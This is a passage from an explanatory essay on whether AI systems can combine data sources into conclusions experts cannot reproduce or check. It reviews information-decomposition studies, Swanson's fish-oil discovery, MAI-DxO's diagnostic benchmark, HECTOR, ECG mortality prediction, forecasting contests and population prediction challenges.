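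Researchers also use the decomposition to test whether AI models combine their inputs. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, studied 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. They recorded each model's answers, repeated the test with the image replaced by random noise and again with the text replaced, and estimated the four parts from the differences. The calculation does not use the correct answers, so it measures synergy in how a model decides, which may differ from the synergy in the world.

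On two general tests, models with more synergy tended to be more accurate (the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.75). On a test about medical images, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.43 with synergy, and nearly the same correlation, 0.41, with the information that models drew from language alone. Xiu and colleagues suggest that a model's background knowledge limits what it can gain from combining inputs on such questions. They also caution that these are correlations, and that replacing an input with noise only approximates removing it.

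Estimates from medical records can also be skewed because many patients have not had every test. In a clinical example described by Wen and colleagues, an analysis of patients with complete data put the diagnostic information unique to a chest X-ray at 5%. Correcting for the missing data lowered the estimate to 1.8%.

### Connection

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson showed that published research can imply a discovery that nobody has yet made. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes it as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because researchers in separate fields are unaware of one another.

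In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. *EpiphaNet* recounts that a few reports described unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells in Raynaud's patients. Other articles, which did not mention Raynaud's, showed that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, these findings suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, a conclusion nobody had published. The evidence came from 25 articles about fish oil and the blood and 34 about similar blood changes and Raynaud's.

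A chain of this sort is only a reason to run a trial, because thick blood might be a result of poor circulation and play no part in the attacks, or fish oil might thin it too little to matter. Swanson's *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) cites a trial of 32 patients as support. The trial, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), compared fish oil with olive oil. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients with no underlying disease in whom cold brought on an attack at the start, it no longer did so at a later visit in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil and 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit. The trial was small, and its results support a narrower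 claim than Swanson's original suggestion, which was about Raynaud's patients in general.

Swanson was not a physician, and anyone who reads the articles can follow the reasoning. The discovery was difficult because there were so many places to look. Ten thousand specialised topics make about fifty million pairs, and most pairs have no useful connection.

Software can search all the literature, but it then has to rank what it finds. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes an automated search for topics linked to Raynaud's through other topics. When the researchers ranked the results by the number of shared links, fish oil came 1,025th. Magnesium, which Swanson had connected with migraine, came 166th on the migraine list. A more elaborate measure ranked both lower. People therefore can't find connections of this kind in volume, but once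 somebody proposes one, a specialist can read 59 articles and a trial can test it.

### Learning from people and exceeding them

An AI system trained only to imitate people can also connect what different people know. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives an example with two people and three hidden numbers, x, y and z. Suppose, for illustration, that Anna and Ben both know that x + y + z = 8. Anna also knows that x − y + z = 4, and Ben that x + y − z = 6. Anna can deduce that y is 2 and Ben that z is 1, but neither can work out x − y − z without the other's number. A model trained on both their records has enough information to do so, because x − y − z = 4 + 6 − 8 = 2.

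Cunningham describes four other ways in which an imitator can do better than the people it learned from. It can average out their errors. If three radiologists measure a 10 mm tumour as 9, 11 and 13 mm, they are wrong by 1.7 mm on average, but the average of their measurements is 11 mm, which is wrong by only 1 mm. Goldberg's equations probably outperformed the clinicians they imitated for a similar reason. An imitator can also combine the expertise of different specialists. A model that learned children's scans from a paediatric radiologist and animals' scans from a veterinary one could outperform either of them across both kinds of scan.

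The remaining two gains are more speculative. A model may start with different expectations from people about which patterns are likely, and so find a cycle in astronomical records that the astronomers who made them missed. It may also use knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. For example, people often recognise persuasive writing that they could not produce, so a model that had learned to predict their ratings could search for a text that they would rate higher than anything they could write.

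Averaging and specialisation can make a model better overall than any one person, but on each question there may still be someone who does better. Cunningham argues that to outperform the best person on every question, a model needs to connect what different people know, have different expectations, or draw on unspoken knowledge.

The people also have to write mostly about what they know. Cunningham conjectures that if Anna and Ben had recorded guesses about every possible question, the model would have learned the average of their beliefs and done worse than each person on the questions that person had studied.

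In 2023 Cunningham found little evidence that imitators outperform people in this strong sense. One reason is that many tests treat human answers as ground truth, so a system that corrects a human mistake is marked wrong. Comparing predictions with patients' later records, as Li and colleagues did for Saga, avoids this problem.

### Early and late merging

Whether an AI system can use synergy depends partly on when it merges its sources. Typically, a separate component first encodes each source as a vector, like the embeddings described earlier. Engineers call the merging step fusion, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In early fusion, the system joins the sources' features end to end and gives them all to one model. In late fusion, a separate model produces a judgement from each source, and the system averages the judgements or takes a vote. In intermediate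 fusion, the system processes each source separately, then combines the results before producing a judgement.

Late fusion cannot solve the exclusive-or example. The model given only the scan predicts a 50% chance of response for every patient, and so does the model given only the blood test. The final stage receives the same two predictions for all four rows of the table, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the rows.

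Averaging the verdicts of separate models, or taking a vote, can waste evidence. Suppose twelve models each receive a different one of twelve independent cues for cancer, and each reports a probability of about 2%. The average is 2% and the vote is unanimously against cancer, although the correct probability is 98%. A better rule would convert each verdict back into a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios. But that rule would also give 98% if all twelve models had received the same cue, because the verdicts don't show what evidence they were based on. A meeting of twelve specialists who report only their conclusions has the same weakness.

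Early fusion makes synergy available to the model, but the model also has to be able to represent it. A model that only adds up weighted inputs cannot represent exclusive-or, where patients respond if they have exactly one of two markers. It would have to score patients with neither marker below the threshold for a response and patients with either marker alone above it. Patients with both markers would then score even higher, so the model would wrongly predict that they respond. To avoid this error, the model needs a term for the combination, such as the product of the two markers.

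Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues used simulated patients to test what is gained by combining different kinds of data. Their score was the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. When the outcome depended on interactions between sources, their system scored 0.034 to 0.043 higher than a model that only added the sources' effects together. The difference was at most 0.011 when the outcome depended on a single underlying factor. The gains were modest, and averaging separate predictions or using a different well-tuned model was often as good or better.

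Early merging can also hurt performance. Yang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of examples that needed redundant, unique or synergistic information. Late fusion did much worse when most of the examples needed synergy, but models trained on all the sources jointly did worse than others when much of the information was redundant. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the easiest source dominating training, so that the model learns too little from the rest.

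A system can therefore merge its sources before any verdict and still miss what the combination reveals. Wen and colleagues report that one such system for detecting sarcasm scored about 89% when the sources carried the same signal and about 24% when only the combination gave the sarcasm away. (The score, called F1, reflects both how many sarcastic remarks a system finds and how often it is right when it reports one.)

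### Why the merged result is hard to turn back into reasons

Anyone could break Burgess's parole score down into its factors. But after early or intermediate fusion, a number inside the model may depend on the scan, the blood results and the notes together, and it may not match any finding a doctor would recognise.

Full access to the model would not always help, because there may be no good answer to how much each source contributed. The obvious test is to remove a source and measure how much information is lost. In the exclusive-or example, removing either the scan or the blood test loses 1 bit, so their contributions add up to 2 bits, although the two together supply only 1. With three copies of the same fact, removing any one copy loses nothing, so each seems to contribute nothing, although together they supply all the information. In both cases, a list of reasons with a weight beside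 each would be misleading.

Some models contain numbers that look like such a list, called attention weights, which set how much of each source's vector goes into the merged one. In BioSync these weights stayed nearly equal, and their rank correlation with the effect of removing each source ranged from −0.32 to 0.32. BioSync has only 1,119 adjustable numbers, so even a very small model can have weights that do not explain its conclusions. In a redesigned version, the weights followed how reliable each sensor was, with a correlation of 0.78. That would help an overseer notice a faulty sensor but would not explain why a patient's score was high.

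Suppose the system's conclusion about the lung shadow depends on a certain texture in the scan together with a certain genetic variant, and neither means anything alone. A radiologist looking at the scan and a geneticist looking at the genetic data would each see no reason for concern. If someone identified the pair, the hospital could at least count how many earlier patients with both had turned out to have cancer. But if the conclusion depends on forty yes-or-no findings that all interact, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and probably no earlier patient had the same one.

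## Where machine integration already outperforms experts

Premise 2 is that AI systems can reach some of the true conclusions that people cannot reach by combining the data themselves. Wins by machines over experts are evidence for this premise, but they do not establish it on their own, because a machine can win without being better at combining data. For example, it may recognise a disease the expert has never encountered, or detect more in a single scan. For each win, we should therefore ask what the system combined and whether combining it made the difference.

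### Diagnosis by a simulated panel

On 22 October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), an AI system that works through a medical case step by step. Most earlier tests gave a model all the symptoms and results at once. Dominic King, the head of Microsoft AI's health unit, explained why that is unrealistic: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*).

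Microsoft built a diagnostic test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described in an early version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital with a fever, failing lungs and cloudy patches on his scan. The participant can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the whole case file and releases only what the participant asks for. If a participant orders a test that the patient's own doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because in pilot studies it had replied "Not Available" and participants could tell from the reply that they were on the wrong track. Physicians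 who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave the diagnosis away.

Another language model compares each answer with the diagnosis that the journal published and marks it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct. An answer with a mark of 4 names the right disease but misses a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Microsoft's physicians also marked 112 of the answers. They disagreed with the model about five, and in four of those they thought its mark was too low.

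In the published study, physicians solved 22% of the cases from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). This version of MAI-DxO, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 language model, solved 83%. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜, gives more detailed results, including the estimated cost of the consultations and tests each participant ordered.

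| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of MAI-DxO's advantage over physicians comes from its underlying model, GPT-5. MAI-DxO is about 47 percentage points ahead of the physicians, and GPT-5 alone is about 43 points ahead. The orchestration adds the other 4.3 points and cuts the cost by about a third.

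Orchestration here means that one model plays five doctors in turn. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises it after every finding. The second chooses the tests that would best distinguish them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for inconsistencies. Since all five are the same model, the panel adds no knowledge. It probably helps by making the model apply its existing knowledge more consistently, just as Goldberg's equations applied the clinicians' policies more consistently than the clinicians did.

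The early version of the study supports this reading. Nori and colleagues tried the panel on models from several companies, and accuracy rose by 11 points on average, with the largest gains for weaker models. The panel raised the accuracy of o3, an older OpenAI model, from 78.6% to 81.9%, but this gain was not statistically significant. Running several panels in parallel and choosing among their answers raised it to 85.5%.

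One case shows what the panel can add. A patient had been falling repeatedly for months, with weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. As 字母榜 recounts, GPT-5 alone pursued a nerve disorder, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's gastric bypass and to a diet with little fruit, and proposed scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. A blood test confirmed it. This is a connection in the sense of the previous section, because the facts were all available and only needed to be put together. Any doctor can also understand the conclusion at once and check it with one inexpensive test.

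### Whom MAI-DxO beat

The physicians in the early version of the study were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, 17 of them in primary care, with a median of 12 years' experience. They spent an average of just under 12 minutes on each case and ordered about seven tests. The best of them solved 41% of the cases. Nori and colleagues did not allow them to look anything up, because the cases and their answers are online. In the published study, some physicians could use references, which raised the share of cases solved from 22% to 36%.

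Generalists would normally refer patients like these to specialists. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a hospital team. The published study did not include specialist teams either.

However, the journal could print a diagnosis for each of the 304 cases only because doctors had eventually reached one, using whatever specialists, tests and time they needed. No case can therefore be beyond the capacity of a well-equipped team, and a system that solved all 304 would only have matched such teams, though it might have done so faster and more cheaply. MAI-DxO's conclusions are beyond a lone generalist in the sense of reproduction, but they are not beyond medicine in any of the four senses.

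Memorisation could also explain the scores, since some models' training data may have included the published cases. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases until they had finished designing the system. Most of these were published after the models' training data ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the rest, so memorisation probably does not explain much.

It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from integration, because the test measures at least three abilities at once: knowing about rare diseases, asking for the right evidence and combining it. A physician who has never seen a case of scurvy, or who orders the wrong scan, may fail before combining any evidence. Giving physicians and the AI system the same complete file would separate the ability to combine evidence from the other two.

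The evidence in the test is also less varied than it looks. The Gatekeeper replies in plain language, so a scan reaches MAI-DxO as a written description of an image that somebody else has already interpreted. This resembles the late merging described in the previous section, and it means the system could not have found a pattern that depends on a texture nobody wrote down. It combines many written findings with the model's medical knowledge.

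The test also could not measure false alarms, because none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. This matters to an overseer because a system inclined to suspect rare diseases would do well on these cases but might do a good deal of harm among patients with colds.

### Emergency patients

Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO on 325 cases from a database of emergency admissions, which are closer to everyday medicine. The system diagnosed 80% of them correctly, against 47% for physicians. This 33-point difference is smaller than the 47-point difference on the harder cases, as one would expect if those cases had put generalists at a special disadvantage.

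A system's percentage score means little without a human score on the same cases. Physicians found the emergency cases easier than the journal's puzzles, while MAI-DxO did slightly worse on them. MIRA, another system from 2026, is an agent (a model that takes actions through software) that has to find the relevant entries in a sandboxed health record itself. It scored 88.9% on 574 emergency cases, compared with MAI-DxO's 80%, but the two systems were tested on different cases, so this does not show that MIRA is the better diagnostician. MIRA's score alone also does not show that it outperforms physicians.

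Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the records of real patients. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from the first assessment in the emergency department to admission to the hospital. The model matched the doctors and often outperformed them. At the first assessment, it was right or very nearly right in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 55.3% for the doctors, a difference of nine patients.

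The model's lead over the doctors was largest at the first assessment, when the record contained the least information, and shrank as more results arrived. If the lead came from integrating information better, it should have grown instead. This is weak evidence, because both the model and the doctors scored higher by the time of admission, which left less room for a gap. But it fits the suspicion that these models outperform doctors largely because of what they already know. The model also read only text, so the study did not test combining text with images.

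Neither these results nor MAI-DxO's show that patients would do better. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan a study in which emergency department patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments.

### Prognosis from tissue and stage

Studies of prognosis come closer to the original worry because they use raw images and predict future outcomes. HECTOR is a model that predicts whether cancer of the lining of the womb will return in a distant part of the body after surgery. Predicting this helps doctors decide who should have chemotherapy. In *Prediction of recurrence risk in endometrial cancer with multimodal deep learning*, Volinsky-Fremond and colleagues (2024) developed and tested the model with data from 2,072 patients, some of whom had taken part in randomised trials with long follow-up.

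HECTOR combines a digital image of a stained slice of the tumour with the tumour's stage (how far it had spread at surgery). Its C-index is roughly the probability that, of two patients, it gives the higher risk to the one whose cancer returns sooner. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. HECTOR scored 0.789, 0.828 and 0.815 on three groups of patients it had not been trained on. After ten years, 97.0% of the patients in its low-risk group were free of distant recurrence, compared with 58.1% of those in its high-risk group.

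HECTOR did better than the best existing method, in which specialists combine a pathologist's findings from the tissue with molecular tests of the tumour. That method applies a set of rules to expert findings, so it is harder to beat than an expert's overall impression, since such impressions have often done worse than rules.

HECTOR used fewer kinds of data than the method it beat, so its success is not clear evidence for combining many kinds of data. Its only inputs were the tissue slide and the cancer's stage, and it estimated the tumour's molecular class from the image instead of using molecular test results. It most likely succeeded because the image holds far more information about what will happen to the patient than pathologists have learned to extract. Stage surely contributes too, since a cancer that has already spread is more dangerous, but doctors have always been able to take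 stage into account.

No pathologist could look at a slide and produce HECTOR's risk estimates. People can partly understand the estimates, because Volinsky-Fremond and colleagues identified features of the tissue and of the tumour's genes that were associated with the risk groups. People can also check the estimates, although this takes ten years.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) more directly compared using one source of data with using two in *Pan-cancer integrative histology-genomic analysis via multimodal deep learning*. They trained models to predict survival in 14 types of cancer from tissue images alone, molecular data alone, or both. On average, the combined model ranked patients by survival most accurately, but its C-index was only a few hundredths higher than the molecular model's, and all three models were much less accurate than HECTOR. The gain from combining sources was also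 much smaller than the gap between machines and people in the diagnostic tests.

### Forecasting

To predict whether a central bank will raise interest rates by June, forecasters combine news reports, economic figures, the bank's past behaviour and an estimate of how often such rises happen. The correct answer is clear once June arrives, because the bank has either raised rates or not.

Metaculus, a website that hosts forecasting contests, runs a regular tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for both people and machines. AI systems took the first two places in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI system had won before. This may be partly because a program can reread the news and revise every forecast each morning, while human entrants have less time because of jobs and families. The winner of a contest with many entrants has also usually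 been lucky as well as skilled.

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In summer 2026, the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

The forecasting contest is the only one of these in which AI competed against a team of people with ordinary tools and a deadline, which is the standard that matters most for oversight. It is also the only one that AI did not win. Teamwork may explain the result, because a team can pool what its members know and average out their errors, while the generalists who faced MAI-DxO worked alone and could do neither. But forecasting differs from medicine in many ways, so the pattern may be a coincidence.

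So far, the controlled comparison shows AI systems matching a good human team, but premise 2 requires them to exceed one. The bots may still have reached some conclusions that people could not, because two teams with equal scores can be right about different questions. In that case, a combination of their forecasts should beat either team's alone. The tie is also unlikely to last if the bots keep improving at anything near the rate of the past two years.

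It is unclear whether the bots improved because they combined different kinds of data. Better language models know more, search better and reason better, and a score per question does not separate these effects. One could measure how much each source adds to accuracy by running the same bot with and without news, or with and without past statistics.

### Large gains from a single source

The most striking example of a machine reaching a conclusion that experts could not involves hardly any integration of different kinds of data. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. *Prediction of mortality from 12-lead electrocardiogram voltage data using a deep neural network* (Raghunath and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on more than a million ECGs to predict who would die within a year. Given a randomly chosen patient who died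 within the year and another who survived, the network assigns a higher risk to the patient who died about 88% of the time.

The researchers then looked only at the 45,285 patients whose ECG a physician had read as normal, and the figure was still 85%. Cardiologists who examined such tracings without knowing the outcomes could not see many of the features that separated the patients who died from those who lived.

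Some of that information may be mundane. Older people's hearts, for instance, produce slightly different tracings, and older people are more likely to die. Even so, people cannot reproduce the result or, at least for now, understand it, although it required only a tracing that takes a few seconds to record and fits on a sheet of paper. They can still check it against death records.

Breast screening is a less dramatic example, but the evidence is stronger. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each set of breast X-rays. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in standard screening, and raised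 no more false alarms.

The trial checked screening results by confirming suspected cancers with further tests and using follow-up to identify missed cancers that were diagnosed between screenings. These later cancers were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it remains uncertain how many dangerous cancers the method catches early. The trial's interim results also showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload.

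Here radiologists and the AI system together achieved a gain in volume and some gain in detection, so the result does not show that the system alone is better than a radiologist. Both gains came from a single kind of data, the X-rays that radiologists had always read.

### Removing one source at a time

Outperforming experts is therefore poor evidence about the value of integration until researchers measure how much of the advantage remains when the system has fewer sources of data. To do this, they train the system on every source, then retrain it with sources removed one at a time, such as the genome or the scan, and score each version on the same new patients. Integration contributes the difference in accuracy between the full system and the best single-source version.

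Suppose researchers do this for patients with lung shadows, and the score is again the probability that a patient with cancer ranks above one without it.

| | Scan only | Scan and records |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Radiologists | 0.70 | 0.75 |

When both have all the data, the system beats the radiologists by 0.11, mainly because it is better at reading scans. Medical records add only 0.02 to its score, so it would still beat the fully informed radiologists without them.

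The second row also matters, although researchers rarely collect this data. In this example, the radiologists gain 0.05 from the records, more than the system does, but still score lower. Part of the difference in gains might arise because scores near the top of the scale are harder to improve. Premise 2 is about conclusions that depend on combining more information than people can manage, so the best evidence for it would be a system that gains much more from each added source than experts do.

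When researchers test a system by removing a source of data, they should retrain it, because a system trained with genomes may fail without them even if they add little useful information. They should also remove sources in groups, since sources that repeat each other look worthless when removed one at a time. If the full system beats every smaller version, it may have found synergy between the sources or only added up independent clues. Comparing it with a model that can only add up clues would help to show which.

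By this test, the evidence for machine integration is weaker than the headlines suggest. Chen and colleagues removed data sources and found that including them gave a real but small benefit, but they did not compare the system with physicians. Nori and colleagues came close to such a test with versions of MAI-DxO that had to answer from the opening sentences alone, or could ask questions but not order tests. Accuracy fell as the budget for tests shrank, so the system does depend on the evidence it gathers. But those versions limited the amount of evidence rather than removing one kind of data and leaving the others. The section "Where more data and more kinds of data have not helped" covers removal tests and prediction challenges in which extra sources added little.

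Premise 2 is well supported if "people" means one expert working alone and any conclusion that expert would not have reached counts. The argument needs a stronger version, in which the conclusion depends on combining kinds of data and is beyond a competent team, and that version has much less support. HECTOR and the ECG network probably do exceed what any team could do by eye, but mainly by extracting more from one source, so if such systems are hard to oversee, the number of sources they combine is not the cause.

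### Every one of these cases had an answer

Researchers could check the answers of all these systems. The journal had published its diagnoses, death records showed who had died within a year of an ECG, and the outcome of each forecasting question eventually became known. Such checks were necessary, because without a ground truth nobody could have said that the machine was right and the experts were wrong.

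That creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to hold premises 2 and 3 together. Premise 3 says that people cannot check what they cannot reproduce. But the cardiologists could not reproduce the ECG network's predictions, and the only reason to believe that those predictions are any good is that researchers checked them. The same evidence that supports premise 2 is evidence against premise 3. Its defenders can reply that they mean other conclusions, for which no score will ever exist. They may be right that there are such conclusions, but then none of the results above shows that AI systems get them right, and premise 2 needs separate support in those cases. (Whether success on scored cases can provide it is a matter for "Whether an opaque but reliable system deserves belief".)

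The checks also took very different amounts of time. A blood test for vitamin C takes days, so a doctor who suspects scurvy can confirm it before treating the patient. Checking an ECG prediction takes a year, and checking one of HECTOR's takes ten. By then the researchers know how often the model is right, which is useful for every later patient. But the woman whose tumour HECTOR assessed had to decide about chemotherapy within weeks of her operation, when nobody could tell her whether the model was right about her.

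## Where more data and more kinds of data have not helped

When AI systems have outperformed experts, their advantage has usually come from background knowledge or from reading a single source well. Other projects have tested more directly whether combining sources helps. They gave researchers or AI systems far more material than anyone could read, then scored their conclusions. The extra material often added little, and in one case two survey questions accounted for most of the accuracy.

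### Predicting people's lives

The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020. It used data from interviews, tests and home visits in a study that had followed American families from a child's birth to the age of nine. The data covered 4,242 families and 12,942 variables, and 160 teams used them to try to predict six outcomes for the same families when the child was fifteen. None of the predictions was very accurate, according to *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026). The best entries were only modestly better than a linear regression on four variables that an expert had chosen.

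The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell and colleagues applied one procedure to 484 outcomes from the same study, such as household income, school suspensions and how often the teenager ate breakfast. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using data with more than 15,000 features (columns of data, after cleaning). Their score, R², compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

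R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a useless one scores 0 or less. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

This is good evidence that thousands of weak cues do not always add up to a strong prediction, but it is weaker evidence about synergy. Before fitting a model, the procedure kept at most 50 features, chosen by how closely each tracked the outcome on its own, so it would have discarded both markers in the exclusive-or example. The teams in the original Challenge could look for such pairs, but 12,942 variables make about 84 million pairs, far too many to test reliably on a few thousand families.

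### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later challenge in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Government registers supplied about 25 years of records on income, work, housing and family ties for all 5.9 million people in that age group, so a small sample cannot explain the challenge's results. A separate survey covered health, values and plans for children, but the organisers knew the outcome for only 1,382 of its respondents.

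Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child, so a model that predicted "no child" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time. The best register model was right 87% of the time, which sounds impressive until one compares the two figures. Sivak and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which ignores correct predictions of "no child". It combines *precision*, the share of people predicted to have a child who did, with *recall*, the share of people who had a child whom the model identified:

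F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had an F1 score of 0.59. A model scores 1 only if it finds every case and raises no false alarms. Among 1,000 residents, about 150 had a child. The register model would pick out about 175 people, and 96 of them would be among the 150, which is a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%.

| Method | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on basic demographic facts | Registers | 0.19 |
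| Transformer | Registers | 0.57 |
| Language model | Registers | 0.57 |
| Decision trees (best entry) | Registers | 0.59 |
| Regression on basic demographic facts | Survey | 0.25 |
| Regression on stated intentions alone | Survey | 0.64 |
| Decision trees (best entry) | Survey | 0.76 |

The winning models used an established method that combines many decision trees, each of which classifies people through a series of simple questions. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, did slightly worse, even though it had been trained on about 19 million life histories written as sequences of events. A language model was given each life as about three pages of prose. Its team had added a decision-tree model's prediction to the text, and reported that this sentence was the main reason for the language model's score.

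The extra register data did help, though the jump from 0.19 to 0.59 overstates the gain. The demographic regression predicted a child only when the estimated probability was above 50%, while several teams had adjusted their threshold to maximise F1. A fairer comparison is how often each model ranks someone who had a child above someone who did not. By that measure, the demographic regression scored 0.79 and the best register model 0.89.

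The survey and register scores are not directly comparable either, because more of the survey group had a child (22%), and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. When Sivak and colleagues matched the proportion who had a child, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. They also ran both models on the same survey respondents, and the register model made larger errors, even though it was trained on data from about four million people, compared with about a thousand for the survey model.

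### What people said they intended

The survey's advantage came largely from two questions, which asked whether respondents expected to have children or more children, and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. A regression on the answers scored 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models did better. Predicting that people would do what they said, with no further fitting, scored 0.62. Removing the questions about intentions lowered the best model's score from 0.76 to 0.65, even though it still had dozens of other variables.

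People already combine many kinds of information when they form an intention. Somebody who hopes to have a child within two years has probably considered their relationship, health, money and age, along with much that no register records. Experts did badly in Meehl's comparisons when they combined evidence about other people, but these respondents were describing their own plans and could also act on them. The finding therefore does not carry over to every kind of prediction, because patients cannot report some outcomes in advance, such as whether a lung cancer will spread.

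Sivak and colleagues also tried combining models to improve the predictions. They averaged the models' predictions, trained a further model on them and pooled the variables that different teams had chosen. None of this beat the best single model. Averaging removes errors only when they differ, and the strongest models tended to fail on the same people. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of those who had a child.

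Combining the two sources worked better. When Sivak and colleagues gave a version of the survey model the register model's prediction as an extra variable, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68, though the size of the gain is uncertain because the survey test group had only 395 people. Part of the gain came from facts that only the registers contained, and part from patterns that are easier to learn from millions of people. But adding the prediction of a register model trained only on the survey's own respondents, using only facts the survey already covered, lowered F1 to 0.60. In that case the second source mostly repeated the first, much like the double-counted evidence in the earlier cancer example.

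### How much of the failure is chance

A low score may mean that the data are incomplete, that the method is poor or that nobody could have predicted the outcome. To estimate how much chance limits the score, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, partnership and intentions affect whether people have a child. Everyone acts consistently on their intention, but chance determines how quickly a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy ends in a birth and whether contraception fails. The researchers then fitted a model to the simulated births using the same three facts. Because that model had all the relevant information except the chance outcomes, its F1 score is an estimate of the highest anyone could reach.

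The ceiling depends mainly on how many births result from failed contraception. If 1% of births do, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If 17% do, which would mean that every unplanned birth in the Netherlands resulted from a random contraceptive failure, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88.

The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score, and on these figures chance accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of that, or between a quarter and three-fifths. For the register model, chance accounts for at most 0.12 of a 0.41 shortfall. The rest could come from missing information, weak methods or kinds of luck that the simulation left out, such as losing a job or meeting a partner. Weak methods probably explain the least of it, since very different approaches scored similarly. Data on more people would not help much either, because the register model improved little after the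 first 100,000.

These ceilings are rough estimates. Some of what the simulation treats as luck, such as differences in fertility between people of the same age, may depend partly on genes or measurable exposures, which would raise the ceilings. But real couples also change their minds, separate or postpone trying, and accounting for this would lower them. Sivak and colleagues think their ceilings are, on balance, too high.

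The ceiling also matters for premise 1, the claim that some truths take more data than people can combine. Whether a couple has a child by 2023 may depend on the month they happen to conceive. If so, there is a true answer in 2023, but no combination of records from 2020 contains it, and the best anyone could have done in 2020 was estimate the probability well. Whether a small cancer will spread within a year may be partly unpredictable in the same way. An overseer who sees a system fail on such cases should not assume that a better system or more data would have succeeded.

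### Joining data to published research

Chance matters less when existing data and papers already imply the answer, as they did for fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system for finding such answers. A scientist gives it a research question and a dataset, and it works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. It collects summaries of the results in a shared record and uses that record to write its reports. It has had some success. Using measurements of the brains of cooled mice, it reached the same main conclusion as a human team whose work was unpublished at the time.

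Mitchener and colleagues asked expert scientists whether each of 102 statements from three reports was accurate. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for each statement.

| Kind of statement | What the experts did | Held up |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature | Looked for support in published research | 82.1% |
| Interpretation joining the two | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% |

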